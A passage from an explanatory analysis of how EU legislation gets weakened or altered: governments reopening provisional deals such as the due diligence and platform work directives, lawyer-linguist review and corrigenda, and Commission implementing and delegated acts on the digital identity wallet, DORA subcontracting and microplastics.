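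The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records, judged that the deal to amend the law largely kept a risk-based approach covering the full supply chain. Companies must still look for harm and act on it, but they start with a general survey based on information they can reasonably obtain. The 2023 deal required a company to end a business relationship as a last resort if it could not stop the harm. The amended law requires only that it suspend the relationship, unless suspension would clearly do more harm.

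The centre also reports that the Parliament passed the cuts with far-right votes. Members had rushed to pass the original law before the 2024 elections, and the majority in the chamber had changed since then. It is doubtful that the new Parliament would have passed any due diligence law, so Wolters and her colleagues may still have been right to accept the law they could get.

### Platform work and car emissions

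The Platform Work Directive lost a central provision before governments accepted it. The directive covers people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders and drivers. It regulates algorithmic management, in which software assigns tasks, monitors workers or suspends their accounts. It also creates a presumption of employment. Where the presumption applies, the platform must prove that a worker is genuinely self-employed.

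According to the Parliament's activity report, negotiators reached a first deal on 12 December 2023, but it failed to win a qualified majority in the Council. After more trilogues, they reached a second deal on 8 February 2024. The first deal listed five signs of control, such as limits on pay or supervision of the work, and any two would have triggered the presumption across the EU. The second deal dropped the list. It requires every member state to create a presumption but lets national law and practice determine when a platform controls a worker. The rules on algorithmic management changed little.

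Even the weaker version failed at first. In mid-February France, Germany, Greece and Estonia withheld their support. Together they had 36.44% of the population, just enough to block the deal, which takes at least four countries with more than 35%. Without Estonia's 0.3% the group would have had only three members, and without Greece it would have had 34.13% of the population. Greece and Estonia then gave their support, and governments confirmed the second deal on 11 March with no changes to the text.

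The rule on car emissions shows that a government can also win a concession without changing the text. Negotiators agreed in October 2022 that new cars and vans must emit no carbon dioxide from 2035, and the Parliament approved the deal in February 2023. In early March Germany said it would not support the law unless the Commission allowed cars that run only on synthetic fuels, which can be made from hydrogen and captured carbon dioxide. Italy, Poland and Bulgaria also objected. The four countries had 41.85% of the EU's population, and the Swedish presidency postponed the vote.

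The agreed text already contained a recital saying that the Commission would propose a way to register such cars after 2035, but Germany wanted a firmer commitment. Later in March the Commission promised to act on the recital, Germany voted in favour, and the Council adopted the law with its wording unchanged. On their own, Italy, Poland and Bulgaria represented only 23.26% of the EU's population, too little to block the law.

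The Commission's promise was weaker than an article in the regulation, because it depended on later proposals and on the votes of other institutions. Germany still gained from it, and the Parliament had no say in it because members had already voted. The 2035 rule has remained unsettled since then. In June 2026 Coreper was giving guidance for work on a new amendment to the same regulation, according to another Council of the EU (2026) record.

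### Why the AI Act passed

France, Germany and Italy also looked able to block the AI Act. In November 2023, during the trilogues, the three governments argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models, the large models that developers adapt for many purposes. The December deal kept binding duties for all general-purpose models and added stricter ones for those with systemic risk, and the three governments would not endorse it until they had seen the final text. All 27 ambassadors endorsed the deal on 2 February 2024.

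A week later Belgium took the due diligence directive off the agenda. The same presidency handled both laws on nearly the same timetable before the same elections, so the deadline cannot explain why one passed and the other failed.

The number of governments with doubts is a better explanation. Fourteen withheld support from the due diligence directive on 28 February. On the AI Act, the three large states had over 47% of the population, but they needed a fourth state to block the law and did not find one. If one smaller government had joined them, the presidency would have faced the same problem as with platform work.

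The negotiators had already met the three governments part of the way by letting providers of general-purpose models demonstrate compliance with the AI Act through codes of practice. A sceptical government could hope to influence those codes later, which made it less urgent to block the law in February. The Act also gave governments things they wanted, such as wide exceptions for their police, while the due diligence directive offered them little beyond the policy itself and would put most of the cost on their companies.

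These reasons fit the outcome, but nobody outside the governments can say how close the three came to abstaining. Germany and France may only have wanted to keep up pressure on the drafters. But the due diligence case suggests that a declared intention to abstain should be taken seriously, because Germany did abstain there, even after two rounds of concessions.

### How often governments reopen a deal

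The Parliament and the Council completed 415 laws in the 2019–2024 term, 355 of them at first reading, according to the Parliament's activity report. The report lists five provisional deals that governments called into question before eventually adopting a law. A sixth file, on the coordination of social security systems, was never adopted.

| Law | Provisional deal | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
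| Social security coordination | March 2019, then December 2021 | Coreper confirmed neither deal, and the file was unfinished when the term ended |
| Bluefin tuna management | November 2020 | Coreper rejected it within 15 days, and a second deal followed in March 2023 |
| Platform work | December 2023 | New deal in February 2024, confirmed in March |
| Corporate due diligence | December 2023 | Approved in March 2024 with a narrower scope |
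| Trade measures for Ukraine | 19 March 2024 | New deal on 8 April, endorsed the next day |
| Nature restoration | Parliament's approval in February 2024 | Council adoption in June 2024 |

Four of the five listed deals passed at first reading, which is 1.1% of the 355 laws passed that way. The fifth, the bluefin tuna law, passed at second reading. Many of the 355 laws were never seriously contested. The institutions completed 118 files without a trilogue, often under an urgent procedure for the pandemic or the war in Ukraine. The five listed deals make up 1.7% of the 297 files that had trilogues, or 2% with the social security file included.

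The Parliament's votes add little to the figure. The report lists two Commission proposals that the plenary rejected, on pesticides and on fishing in the southern Indian Ocean, but no rejected provisional deals.

The risk was higher near the end of the term. Four of the five deals ran into trouble between December 2023 and June 2024, when the institutions were hurrying to finish. *Plenary round-up* (Ferguson and Sochacka, 2024) reports that the Parliament adopted more than 80 laws in its last session. Just under 4% of these were reopened deals, namely the laws on platform work, due diligence and trade with Ukraine.

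Even that figure probably understates the danger for a contested law that imposes costs on business, because the 80 files include routine ones and the report does not sort laws by how much opposition they faced. It also leaves out the car emissions rule, although Germany held up the vote for weeks and obtained a promise in return. The list is therefore a minimum count of the deals that governments reopened, and it gives very little information about concessions they obtained without changing the text.

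## Legal-linguistic review and the correction of errors

Negotiators agree on a compromise text in one language, now almost always English, but the EU has 24 official languages and every version of a law is equally binding. After the member states' ambassadors endorse the deal, the versions are finished by lawyer-linguists, who are lawyers that revise legal texts in their own language. They check every sentence, so they have many chances to alter a provision. But Parliament and the Council must both consent to their changes, and the EU's Court of Justice has struck down acts that staff edited after adoption.

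### From one text to 24

The European Parliament's handbook divides the review into five steps:

1. Coordinating lawyer-linguists from the Parliament or the Council insert the agreed amendments into the Commission's proposal. They check that this consolidated text reflects the deal.
2. They send the consolidated text to the translation services.
3. Coordinating lawyer-linguists from both institutions revise the original-language version to fit the EU's drafting rules.
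4. Where appropriate, they consult the Parliament's negotiating team about their changes, and experts from the member states meet in the Council.
5. The lawyer-linguists finalise every other version on the basis of the original.

The five steps usually fit into eight weeks, but they are less separate than the list suggests. Parliament's lawyer-linguists follow a proposal from beginning to end and suggest compromise wording to the negotiators, according to Ellen Heinemann, who worked in their directorate until 2018 (*The production process of EU directives and their transposition into national law*, 2019).

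Many of the edits follow from drafting conventions. The same idea should have the same term throughout, because a court may assume that different words mean different things. All language versions normally divide a paragraph into the same sentences, so that a reference to "the second sentence" works in each of them. Recitals use "should" where articles use "shall", so an edit from "shall" to "should" in a recital may look like a weakening but only applies this convention.

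Translation can also expose ambiguities in the original. When an English phrase has two meanings that no single Finnish or Greek phrase can convey, the translator has to ask which one the negotiators intended. If all the negotiating parties agree, the lawyer-linguists redraft the English. This removes an ambiguity that would otherwise have reached the courts, possibly resolved differently in each of the 24 language versions.

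### Who must agree to a change

Heinemann reports that the text passes between the two institutions in two or three rounds. Any change to the wording, in English or any other version, needs the agreement of the lawyer-linguists and other interested parties in both institutions, and of the Commission. A party that is satisfied with a provision can therefore keep it by refusing an edit, so a veto at this stage mostly protects the deal.

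National experts are the main outside influence on the review. The Council sends them all the language versions before their meeting. They generally come from the ministry responsible for the subject, sat in the working group that negotiated the Council's position, and may later write the national law that puts a directive into effect. They bring specific proposals, most often about vocabulary. The lawyer-linguists accept a government's request unless one of them objects on behalf of the Parliament or the Council.

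That default favours the government that requests a change, because someone on the other side has to notice that a proposed Latvian or Slovak word is narrower than the English one and object within a few weeks. Most requests are probably harmless. In Heinemann's examples, German experts wanted English terms such as "Front-Office" in the German text. But the choice of word can matter more than it used to, because governments increasingly copy a directive's wording into national law instead of rewriting it, partly to avoid infringement proceedings by the Commission.

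### What staff may not change after adoption

The limits on late editing come from a dispute over a directive, adopted by the Council in March 1986, that set minimum standards for laying hens in battery cages. The United Kingdom challenged the directive and, among other things, disputed the preamble in the version that governments had received. The Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, decided to rely only on the preamble that the ambassadors had submitted to the Council.

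On 23 February 1988 the Court declared the whole directive void. *Council Directive of 7 March 1988* (Council of the European Communities, 1988) attributes this to "certain textual amendments" made to the notified version after adoption. The Council replaced the directive 13 days after the judgment.

A price-fixing case in the plastics industry produced a more precise rule. In December 1988 the commissioners adopted a decision fining producers of PVC. The companies complained about the procedure, and the Court of First Instance ordered the Commission to produce the text that the commissioners had approved, which did not match the published one. Someone had added a paragraph to the reasons and deleted a reference to one company's group, and the German draft differed from the English and French ones. The commissioners had also approved only those three versions, leaving the Dutch and Italian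 texts to a colleague whose term ended before the final text was ready.

The lower court relied on the hens judgment to hold that, after a measure is adopted, any change beyond spelling and grammar must follow the procedure used to adopt it. It saw no need to ask whether the alterations were important. It even treated the decision as legally non-existent.

On appeal, the Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v BASF AG* (1994) rejected that last conclusion but still annulled the decision. The Court confirmed that staff may make "only simple corrections of spelling and grammar" after the commissioners have formally adopted a text, because the people affected must be sure that the text corresponds exactly to what the commissioners intended, and because the reasons for a decision form an indivisible whole with its operative part. An editor therefore cannot justify a late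 change on the ground that it affects only the reasons.

The PVC judgment rests on the commissioners' collective responsibility, so it does not apply directly to a law that the Parliament and the Council adopt together. But the hens case did concern legislation, and together the two judgments explain why the handbook puts the review before the plenary vote. Lawyer-linguists can improve a sentence freely before that vote as long as the institutions consent, since members will vote on the result, but the institution itself has to approve any later change.

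### How the Parliament corrects an adopted text

In 2007, the European Parliament created a procedure for correcting errors, based on a report by the British member Richard Corbett. According to a summary on Parltrack, a website that tracks EU legislative files, errors arise mainly from time pressure, the involvement of at least three institutions and the number of languages.

Rule 241 of the Parliament's rules of procedure (European Parliament, 2023) contains the correction procedure that applied to the AI Act. If another institution has agreed to the text, the Parliament's president first seeks that institution's agreement to the correction. The responsible committee then examines the draft corrigendum and forwards it only if satisfied that there is an error and that the draft corrects it properly. The corrigendum is announced at the next session and counts as approved unless a political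 group, or a twentieth of the members, requests a vote within 24 hours. If members vote it down, it returns to the committee, which can amend it or end the procedure.

The rule is now Rule 251 in the contents list published by the European Parliament (2025), and the 24-hour deadline still applies. The European Parliament's *Minutes of the Sitting of 16 June 2025* (2026) record a corrigendum to a regulation on clearing houses, the firms that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. Members had adopted the text in April 2024, and the Official Journal had published the law that December, six months before the correction.

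The correction procedure is formally another veto point, since a single group can force a vote. But it offers little to an opponent of the law, who would need a majority to defeat the correction, and the uncorrected text that the Parliament had already adopted would then remain. The more realistic danger is that nobody checks the correction. The committee has to decide whether something is an "error", which easily covers a wrong cross-reference but could be stretched to include a sentence that someone regrets.

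The Council of the European Union has its own procedure for smaller mistakes. Its *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025) corrects only the Slovak and Swedish versions of the EU's financial regulation, under a heading for "obvious errors in a number of language versions". The Council also sent that correction to the Parliament.

The institutions sometimes publish an unfinished text on purpose. Heinemann describes 17 directives that appeared in April 2004, just before ten countries joined the EU. From 1 May, every new law also had to appear in the new members' languages, and translating these directives would have delayed them considerably. The institutions published versions that the lawyer-linguists had not fully revised, then reissued the complete texts as corrigenda, mostly in June. The reissued text is the authentic one and prevails over the original.

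### The AI Act's corrected text

The AI Act faced a similar deadline. A full eight-week review would have lasted until 29 March 2024 and pushed the vote into the April session, leaving no room for delay before the elections. The Parliament instead voted in March and corrected the text afterwards. The Council then adopted the corrected version, so both institutions had accepted the wording before it became law, although the Parliament's procedure treated a lack of objections as acceptance.

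The disputed paragraph on police searches of recorded footage shows the kind of changes the editors made. Between the January text and the published law, they renumbered it, changed its style ("prior" became "ex ante") and changed a legal label ("AI system" became "high-risk AI system"). They may have made some of these edits before the March vote rather than in the corrigendum.

The numbering changed throughout the Act. The rules for general-purpose models, which were Articles 52a to 52e in January, became Articles 51 to 56. Editors had to update every cross-reference to match. If they missed one, a duty could refer to the wrong article, and a company could dispute whether the duty applied.

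"Ex ante" and "prior" both mean beforehand, but the "high-risk" label could have mattered. The Act lets providers claim that some systems on the high-risk list are not high-risk, and a duty limited to a "high-risk AI system" would not cover validly exempt systems. However, the January paragraph was already in an article about organisations that use high-risk systems, so a court would probably have read it the same way without the extra words.

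None of these changes weakened the safeguard. But this is one paragraph of a long regulation, and campaigners and members of the Parliament were watching it closely. A change could more easily have gone unnoticed in a technical annex.

The AI Act was one of many laws corrected after the plenary vote. In September 2024 the newly elected Parliament dealt with twenty corrigenda in one batch. One concerned the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, such as software and connected devices. The previous Parliament had voted on that law in March, but the Council could adopt it only in October, after the correction. The handbook treats revision after the plenary vote as exceptional and warns that it normally takes much longer, but after the rush at the end of the 2019–2024 term it had become a common way to finish a law.

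Many members had not sat in the Parliament that adopted those laws. Under the 24-hour rule, a member who started reading when the batch was announced would have had a little over an hour for each corrigendum. The committees' examination was therefore the only serious check, and it happened before most members had any reason to pay attention.

### When language versions differ

Mistakes still get through, and some reach the courts many years later. A 1991 EU directive prohibited tethering calves. The Dutch version used "ketting", meaning chain, while every other version used a general word for tethers. A Dutch farmer who had tied up his calves without a chain argued in a criminal case that he had not broken the rule.

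In 2008, the Court of Justice ruled that when language versions of a law diverge, judges must look at the law's structure and purpose. The purpose of this ban did not depend on what the farmer used to tie the animals, so the narrower Dutch wording did not limit it.

Many questions about differences between language versions never reach the Court of Justice. Dreesen and Hoffmann (2021), in *Comment on the practice of ‚legalistic postproduction‘ in Union law*, point out that only national courts of last instance are obliged to refer questions of interpretation to it. A German judge starts from the German text and, if busy, may not check the others. Public authorities keep even closer to their own language version, because they would have to justify any departure from it. A national version can therefore govern everyday practice for years, although all versions are formally equal.

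Their other example concerns the translation of one word. In 2020 the Commission amended the rules on what manufacturers must report about hazardous chemical mixtures. The English text asks for the "pH value, if available", because some mixtures have no determinable pH value. The Commission's language service proposed translating "available" into German as "verfügbar", which a manufacturer could have taken to mean that it need not report a value it had not measured. Officials in the German and Austrian ministries asked for "vorhanden" instead, which requires the value whenever one exists, and so kept the duty from becoming weaker.

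### The dispute over transparency

The linguist Philipp Dreesen and Lars Hoffmann, who works on national and EU legislation at Germany's environment ministry, consider the language check necessary. But they worry that a government that had lost an argument in the negotiations could also use the procedure that rescued the pH rule, and in an extreme case could bring its position back through a translation. A government that had opposed the ban on tethering calves, for example, would have had an interest in a word as narrow as "chain", although they do not accuse the Dutch government of choosing it for that reason.

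They also doubt that anyone would stop such a request. In their account, the Commission's language service checks only whether a ministry's proposal is compatible with the original wording, and leaves the ministry's experts to decide which interpretation is right. When several translations are possible, the ministry usually gets the one it wants. The risk is smaller for a language that several countries share, such as German, because their governments must agree on the request and often took different positions in the negotiations.

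Their objection is ultimately about democratic authority. Correcting a spelling mistake or a wrong citation leaves the legislators' decision intact, but replacing a word with a supposed synonym may change it, and the new wording does not automatically have the legitimacy of the old. They call for more transparency, reflection and professionalism in the process.

Heinemann's account, written two years earlier, answers part of Dreesen and Hoffmann's criticism. When the Parliament and the Council adopt a law together, translation and revision normally take place before the final vote, and two sets of lawyer-linguists can object to a ministry's proposal. Both of Dreesen and Hoffmann's examples come from other procedures. The Council adopted the calves directive alone, and the pH rule is a Commission act. Their evidence shows that translation can alter an obligation, but not that a government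 has used it to undo a deal between the two institutions.

She does not answer the complaint about transparency. The experts' meeting she describes is internal, and the consent requirement protects the participants, not the companies and citizens subject to the law. Outsiders can compare the text before and after the review, as with the AI Act, but cannot see who asked for a change or why. The institutions could fix much of this with little effort by publishing a marked-up version with each corrigendum.

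For jointly adopted laws, legal-linguistic review seems to prevent many more disputes than it causes and seldom weakens a provision. This judgement rests partly on incentives, because nobody has counted the edits across a large number of laws. A government seeking a weaker rule has better opportunities earlier, when officials are still writing the compromise text and there is less to compare it with.

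Commission acts have fewer safeguards. Heinemann notes that the Commission finalises its own directives without the Parliament's or the Council's lawyer-linguists. The Commission's lawyer-linguists normally revise the draft, which is usually in English, but do not necessarily check every other language version before publication.

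## Delegated and implementing acts that narrow an obligation

A published law often leaves the Commission to settle how an obligation will work in practice. The Commission adopted 1,916 implementing acts in 2023, according to its report *Working of committees in 2023* (2024). That is more than four times the number of laws that the Parliament and the Council completed in the whole 2019–2024 term. Someone who wants a weaker rule no longer needs a majority in both institutions and may only have to persuade the officials who write the draft, because the procedures for stopping a draft favour its adoption.

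### What each act may do

Delegated acts are based on Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows a law to delegate only non-essential matters and requires the law to define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. Implementing acts are based on Article 291.

The Court of Justice restated the limits of implementing acts in February 2023, in a tax dispute involving Fenix International, the company behind OnlyFans. An implementing act may specify what a law already contains, but it may not amend or supplement the law, even in its non-essential elements. The AI Act's computing threshold can therefore change only by delegated act.

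Formally, an implementing act cannot narrow an obligation. But when a law requires "appropriate" protection, someone must decide what is appropriate, and an act that sets a low standard can pass as merely specifying the obligation. The institutions therefore argue in trilogues over which type of act to use. The European Parliament reports that on several files in the 2019–2024 term, the Council and the Commission wanted implementing acts where the Parliament thought delegated acts were needed. When the negotiators could not agree, they sometimes dropped the power to adopt either type of act and wrote the detail into the law.

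Some older laws, including the EU's main chemicals regulation, still use a third route called the regulatory procedure with scrutiny. New laws cannot use it, but the Parliament received 359 measures under it in the 2019–2024 term.

| | Delegated act | Implementing act | Older procedure with scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the law | Supplements or amends non-essential elements | Specifies its content | Supplements or amends non-essential elements |
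| Member states' role before adoption | The Commission consults their experts | A committee usually votes by qualified majority | A committee votes by qualified majority |
| Parliament's power | Veto by a majority of all its members | Non-binding resolution | Veto by a majority of all its members |
| Council's power | Veto by qualified majority | Non-binding objection | Veto by qualified majority, and a decision of its own if the committee does not approve the draft |

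The Commission adopts all these acts but does not always write the first draft. Financial laws often give that task to the EU's supervisory authorities, and the chemicals agency's committees advise on bans before the Commission prepares its text. These drafts and advice can be compared with the Commission's text to see where it departed from what the specialists proposed.

### How often the Parliament and the Council object

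Neither the European Parliament nor the Council can amend a delegated act. Each can only reject it as a whole, within a period set by the law, or withdraw the Commission's power to adopt such acts, if the law allows this.

In the Parliament, an objection to a delegated act needs a majority of all members, so members who abstain or stay away effectively help the Commission. On 26 November 2025, an objection to a delegated act on labelling farm products from Western Sahara failed, although almost two thirds of the members who took a side supported it. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament does not reject European Commission proposal on labelling*, 359 members voted for the objection, one short of the 360 needed, while 188 voted against and 76 abstained.

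The Parliament rarely objects to delegated acts successfully. Its objections stopped 16 between December 2009, when the current treaties took effect, and July 2024, or just under 1% of the 1,713 it received in roughly that period. Another 15 objections reached the plenary in the 2019–2024 term and failed. The Parliament objected more often under the older procedure, to nine of that term's 359 measures, or 2.5%.

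An earlier count, LSE's *A dearth of legislative vetoes*, also found few vetoes by either institution. Between 2006 and 2016, the Parliament vetoed five delegated acts and eight measures under the older procedure, less than 0.8% of its files. The Council issued at least 14 vetoes.

The Commission may avoid many objections by consulting governments and members of the Parliament beforehand, in which case a low number of objections would be a sign that control works. But the Parliament received 901 delegated acts in the 2019–2024 term, about 180 a year, and its members cannot have studied all of them closely. It also waived its right to object to 36 of them, partly because the Commission had adopted many acts late. Such a waiver, called an early non-objection, lets an act take effect without the full waiting period. The 36 waivers in five years were more than twice the number of successful objections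 the Parliament had made in almost fifteen.

In 2024 the Commission adopted a delegated act that would have narrowed a labelling duty. EU food labels must mark engineered nanomaterials with the word "[nano]", and the act would have changed the definition of those materials. According to Parltrack, the new definition would have covered a material only if at least 50% of its particles were nano-sized, while the EU's food safety authority had suggested considering a lower threshold, such as 10%. A powder with 30% nano-sized particles would have needed the label at a 10% threshold but not at 50%. The Parliament objected by 388 votes to 188, with 47 abstentions (HowTheyVote.eu, *Objection pursuant to Rule 111(3)*, 2024).

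A veto is a sensible tool there because the law already contains a definition that can remain if members reject the new one. It works much less well when a duty depends on the Commission's act. If members reject a weak act, they may have to wait for a better one, as they waited years for the Commission's criteria on hormone-disrupting chemicals.

### The committee vote and "no opinion"

The rules for implementing acts are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011). Under the examination procedure, which applies to most important acts, the Commission submits its draft to a committee of member states' representatives. A Commission official chairs the committee without voting, and can change the draft until the vote. The vote has three possible outcomes:

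- If a qualified majority supports the draft, the Commission must adopt it.
- If a qualified majority opposes the draft, the Commission may not adopt it, but can revise it or take it to an appeal committee.
- If neither side has a qualified majority, the committee delivers "no opinion", and the Commission may normally adopt the draft anyway.

As an exception, the Commission may not adopt an act after "no opinion" if the act concerns taxation, financial services or the protection of health or safety, if the law itself rules out adoption, or if at least 14 of the 27 member states oppose the draft. The Commission can still take the draft to the appeal committee, and may adopt it if that committee also reaches no opinion.

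Opponents therefore need far more support to block an implementing act than to block a law in the Council. The first due diligence deal failed in the Council with 13 states in favour, 13 abstaining and one against. The same vote on an implementing act would have produced "no opinion", and the Commission could usually have adopted its draft.

Governments seldom refuse to support Commission drafts. In 2023 the committees delivered 2,039 opinions, of which 31 were "no opinion" and one was negative. The Commission withdrew the draft that received the negative opinion, which concerned the labelling of two novel food ingredients. The appeal committee considered 22 drafts, all but one from the health and food safety department, and reached no opinion on any of them. The Commission adopted all 22. In 2018, according to Parltrack, the appeal committee gave no opinion on 12 drafts, and the Commission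 adopted 11 of them.

The Commission does not always welcome this freedom. In 2017 it proposed changing the appeal rules because it could be legally obliged to decide on a sensitive authorisation while governments avoided taking a position. The Parliament and the Council could not agree on the proposal.

The Parliament has no vote in these committees. Either it or the Council can object that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers, and the Commission must then review the draft and say whether it will keep it. The Parliament adopted 50 resolutions raising this objection in the 2019–2024 term, none of which bound the Commission.

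### Choices reserved for the legislators

The Court of Justice of the European Union can annul an act that exceeds the power granted by the underlying law. Its main ruling on the subject, *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2012), concerned patrols at sea. The Schengen Borders Code, the EU law on external borders, told border guards to watch the border and apprehend people who crossed illegally. In April 2010 the Council used a power in that law to adopt more detailed rules for joint operations. These rules let guards stop and search ships, seize the people on board and take them to another country.

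The Parliament could have opposed the measure beforehand but did not, and the Court held that it could still sue afterwards. The Council argued that the law already set out the aims of border surveillance and that the new rules only helped guards apply international maritime law consistently. The Court replied that the law described the guards' duties abstractly and did not specify what they could do to people or ships.

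The Court then defined essential rules as those that require political choices within the legislators' responsibilities. A court must be able to check this by objective factors, so the legislators cannot make a rule non-essential by calling it a detail. The decision in this case required weighing conflicting interests, and the powers it granted could seriously interfere with the fundamental rights of the people on board. The Court annulled the decision in September 2012 but kept it in force until the legislators replaced it.

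The Council's lawyers saw that the ruling had implications beyond border control. *Judgment of the Court of Justice of 5 September 2012* (Council of the European Union, 2012), a note to the ambassadors, warned that legislators would have to examine more carefully which choices they could hand over, especially where a rule affected fundamental rights.

The judgment protects a law better against additions than against omissions. The Council had added new powers, which a court could compare with the law. If a technical act leaves out a safeguard, a challenger first has to show that the law required the safeguard at that level of detail. Litigation is also slow. The judgment came more than two years after the Council's decision, which is long enough for a company to build a product.

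### Privacy rules for the digital identity wallet

The complaint about the European Digital Identity Wallet mostly concerned omissions. The wallet is a phone app that every member state must provide, and people can use it to prove who they are, or a single fact such as their age. Legislators created it in April 2024 through Regulation (EU) 2024/1183. The regulation bars services from refusing a pseudonym unless EU or national law requires them to identify the user. When a service does not need to know who the person is, the wallet's technical framework must also support techniques that prevent anyone from linking that person's separate transactions.

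The Commission had to write the technical specifications for the EU eID Wallet as implementing acts. The Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works reviewed the drafts in 2024 and found an "alarming lack of important privacy safeguards" that the law required. About a month before the committee stage ended, the group wrote in EDRi's *Rushed EU eID Wallet risks privacy and security* (2024) that the Commission seemed to care more about speed than about making the system safe to use.

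A technical reference can weaken a legal promise. The drafts relied on an international standard for mobile driving licences, in which some privacy protections are optional. One of these protections changes the cryptographic keys that a wallet shows to services. If a wallet keeps showing the same key, two shops can compare records and recognise the same customer, even without knowing the customer's name. epicenter.works' *Amendments* (2024) compared this to "some kind of super cookie" and asked the Commission to make the protections mandatory.

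The draft reproduced in epicenter.works' *Amendments* required wallets to support a separate pseudonym for each service. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2979, which the Commission adopted in November 2024, likewise requires wallets to be able to generate one when a service asks for it. This does little for users whose service never asks. They still have the legal right to a pseudonym, but would have to enforce it against the service.

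epicenter.works also objected to a later set of drafts. Its *eIDAS* argued that they did not clearly distinguish between services that must identify their users by law and services that merely want to. It added that the public register of services using the wallet made it nearly impossible to get an overview of what they did with people's identities. Without one, watchdogs would struggle to find services that ask for more data than they need.

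The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU institutions, was more cautious. EDPS (2024) advised that whether the law contained all the necessary safeguards would ultimately depend on the technical implementation, and that nobody could fully assess the wallet until the Commission had finished all the relevant acts.

Member states raised no formal obstacle. All five opinions the wallet committee delivered in 2024 were positive, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). But governments provide the wallets and must pay for any extra requirements, so their approval is weak evidence that the acts protect users. The Parliament, which had negotiated the law, could raise only non-binding objections.

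The implementing acts did not repeal any safeguard in the 2024 law, and a court would have to apply the law if the two conflicted. The group's case is strongest where the law required an outcome but the specifications made the means of achieving it optional, because developers build to the specifications. Its criticism was of the drafts, so it does not show that every gap remained in the adopted acts.

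### Subcontractors of financial firms

The Commission removed a duty that the EU's supervisors had proposed under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). DORA requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage the risks of their IT systems, including those they buy from outside. A bank may use a software company that runs on another firm's cloud service, which depends on a third company's data centre. A failure at the data centre can stop the bank's payments even if the bank has no contract with the data centre's operator.

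The law requires a contract for IT services to state whether the supplier may subcontract a service that supports a critical or important function, and on what conditions. Article 30(5) required the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), the three EU bodies for banking, insurance and financial markets, to specify what a firm must determine and assess when it allows such subcontracting. They submitted a draft in July 2024. A&O Shearman's *European Commission rejects draft technical standards* lists the draft's main elements, such as the firm's overall risk profile, the checks on suppliers and a description of the services.

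Article 5 of the draft went further and covered the whole chain of subcontractors. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *ESAs Opinion paves the way for the European Commission’s adoption*, it set conditions that firms would have had to include in their contracts. Firms would also have had to monitor the chain, although Dillon Eustace's *The European Commission rejects the RTS on subcontracting under DORA* notes that they could rely on their supplier's information where appropriate.

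The Commission rejected the draft on 21 January 2025, four days after DORA began to apply. In its letter, it argued that monitoring the chain was "not within the scope of the mandate" and that Article 5 and the related recital had to be removed. ESMA's *ESAs acknowledge European Commission's amendments* (2025) announced on 7 March that the supervisors accepted this assessment and recommended no further changes. The Commission adopted the rest of the draft that month as Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532.

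| | Subcontracting rule |
|---|---|
| DORA | The contract must state whether the supplier may subcontract and on what conditions; supervisors specify what firms must assess |
| Supervisors' draft, July 2024 | Risk assessment, checks on suppliers and contract conditions, plus monitoring of the whole chain |
| Adopted rule, March 2025 | The draft without its article on monitoring the chain |

The Commission dropped an obligation that was in the supervisors' draft, but probably not one that the law required. Article 30(5) concerns what a firm should assess "when subcontracting", which suggests a decision at a particular moment, whereas the draft would have required continuing supervision. DORA separately requires firms to consider, before they sign, whether a long or complex chain would impair their ability to monitor the service.

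The supervisors' agreement is weaker support for the Commission's reading than it may appear, because the Commission could have adopted its own version even if they had refused. Still, the objection to the draft resembles the reasoning in the border case. A duty on thousands of firms to monitor companies they have no contract with is a significant burden, and the legislators could have imposed it themselves. Dropping the duty does make it harder for a supervisor to find out how many banks depend on the same data centre.

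### Transition periods for microplastics

For microplastics, the experts' proposal was already strict, and the Commission mainly gave companies more time. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, lets the Commission restrict a substance that poses an unacceptable risk to health or the environment. It does not mention microplastics, so companies' obligations depended entirely on the Commission's act.

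In 2019, at the Commission's request, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) proposed restricting tiny plastic particles that manufacturers add to products on purpose. One ECHA committee assessed the proposal's risks and another its costs and benefits. They completed ECHA's *Opinion on an Annex XV dossier proposing restrictions on intentionally-added microplastics* in December 2020.

Cosmetics were the most expensive part. The economic committee estimated that a ban could cost the industry up to €15 billion over 20 years, according to Citeline's *ECHA Committee Stops Short Of Advising Derogation Or Deadline Extension*. Products left on the skin were particularly difficult because the committee was uncertain how much plastic they released and what replacing it would cost. It still did not recommend an exemption or a longer deadline. Citeline's *European SEAC Opinion Unchanged* reported that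 companies would have to remove microplastics from all cosmetics within six years, and that they might now have to take their objections to member states' authorities.

Environmental groups were already dissatisfied with the transition periods the experts had accepted. ClientEarth wanted no transition for cosmetics, detergents or farm products unless a use was essential and had no alternative. The European Environmental Bureau, a network of such groups, warned in *The road to an effective EU restriction of intentionally added microplastics* (2020) that exemptions and long deadlines could undermine the whole restriction.

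The Commission adopted the ban in September 2023 as Regulation (EU) 2023/2055, which entered into force on 17 October. The periods below run from that date.

| Use | Period in the agency committees' opinion | Period in the adopted regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics that people rinse off | 4 years | 4 years |
| Creams and other products that stay on the skin | 6 years | 6 years |
| Make-up, lip and nail products | 6 years | 12 years, with a warning label after 8 |
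| Detergents | 5 years | 5 years |
| Granules on artificial sports pitches | Containment after 3 years, or a ban after 6 | Ban after 8 years |

Most of the transition periods did not change. The main concession went to make-up, lip and nail products, which manufacturers may sell with microplastics until October 2035, almost 15 years after the committees finished their work. The economic committee's doubts about costs gave the Commission an argument for more time, although the committee had not drawn that conclusion. The duty is delayed but otherwise intact, and the label gives consumers some information before the ban takes effect. But a future Commission will have longer to reconsider the ban.

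The timing of the opinion also matters, because every transition period started only when the regulation took effect, nearly three years later. For creams, the Commission kept the experts' six years, but the ban starts in 2029 instead of around the end of 2026.

### Precision and stricter rules

Secondary rules can make an obligation usable. A cosmetics company cannot tell from REACH's reference to an "unacceptable risk" what to remove from a product. The 2023 regulation sets a limit of 0.01% by weight and a maximum particle size of 5 millimetres for most particles, and an inspector can test a bottle against those figures. Reopening the wallet law each time engineers revised a standard would also be impractical for the Parliament and the Council.

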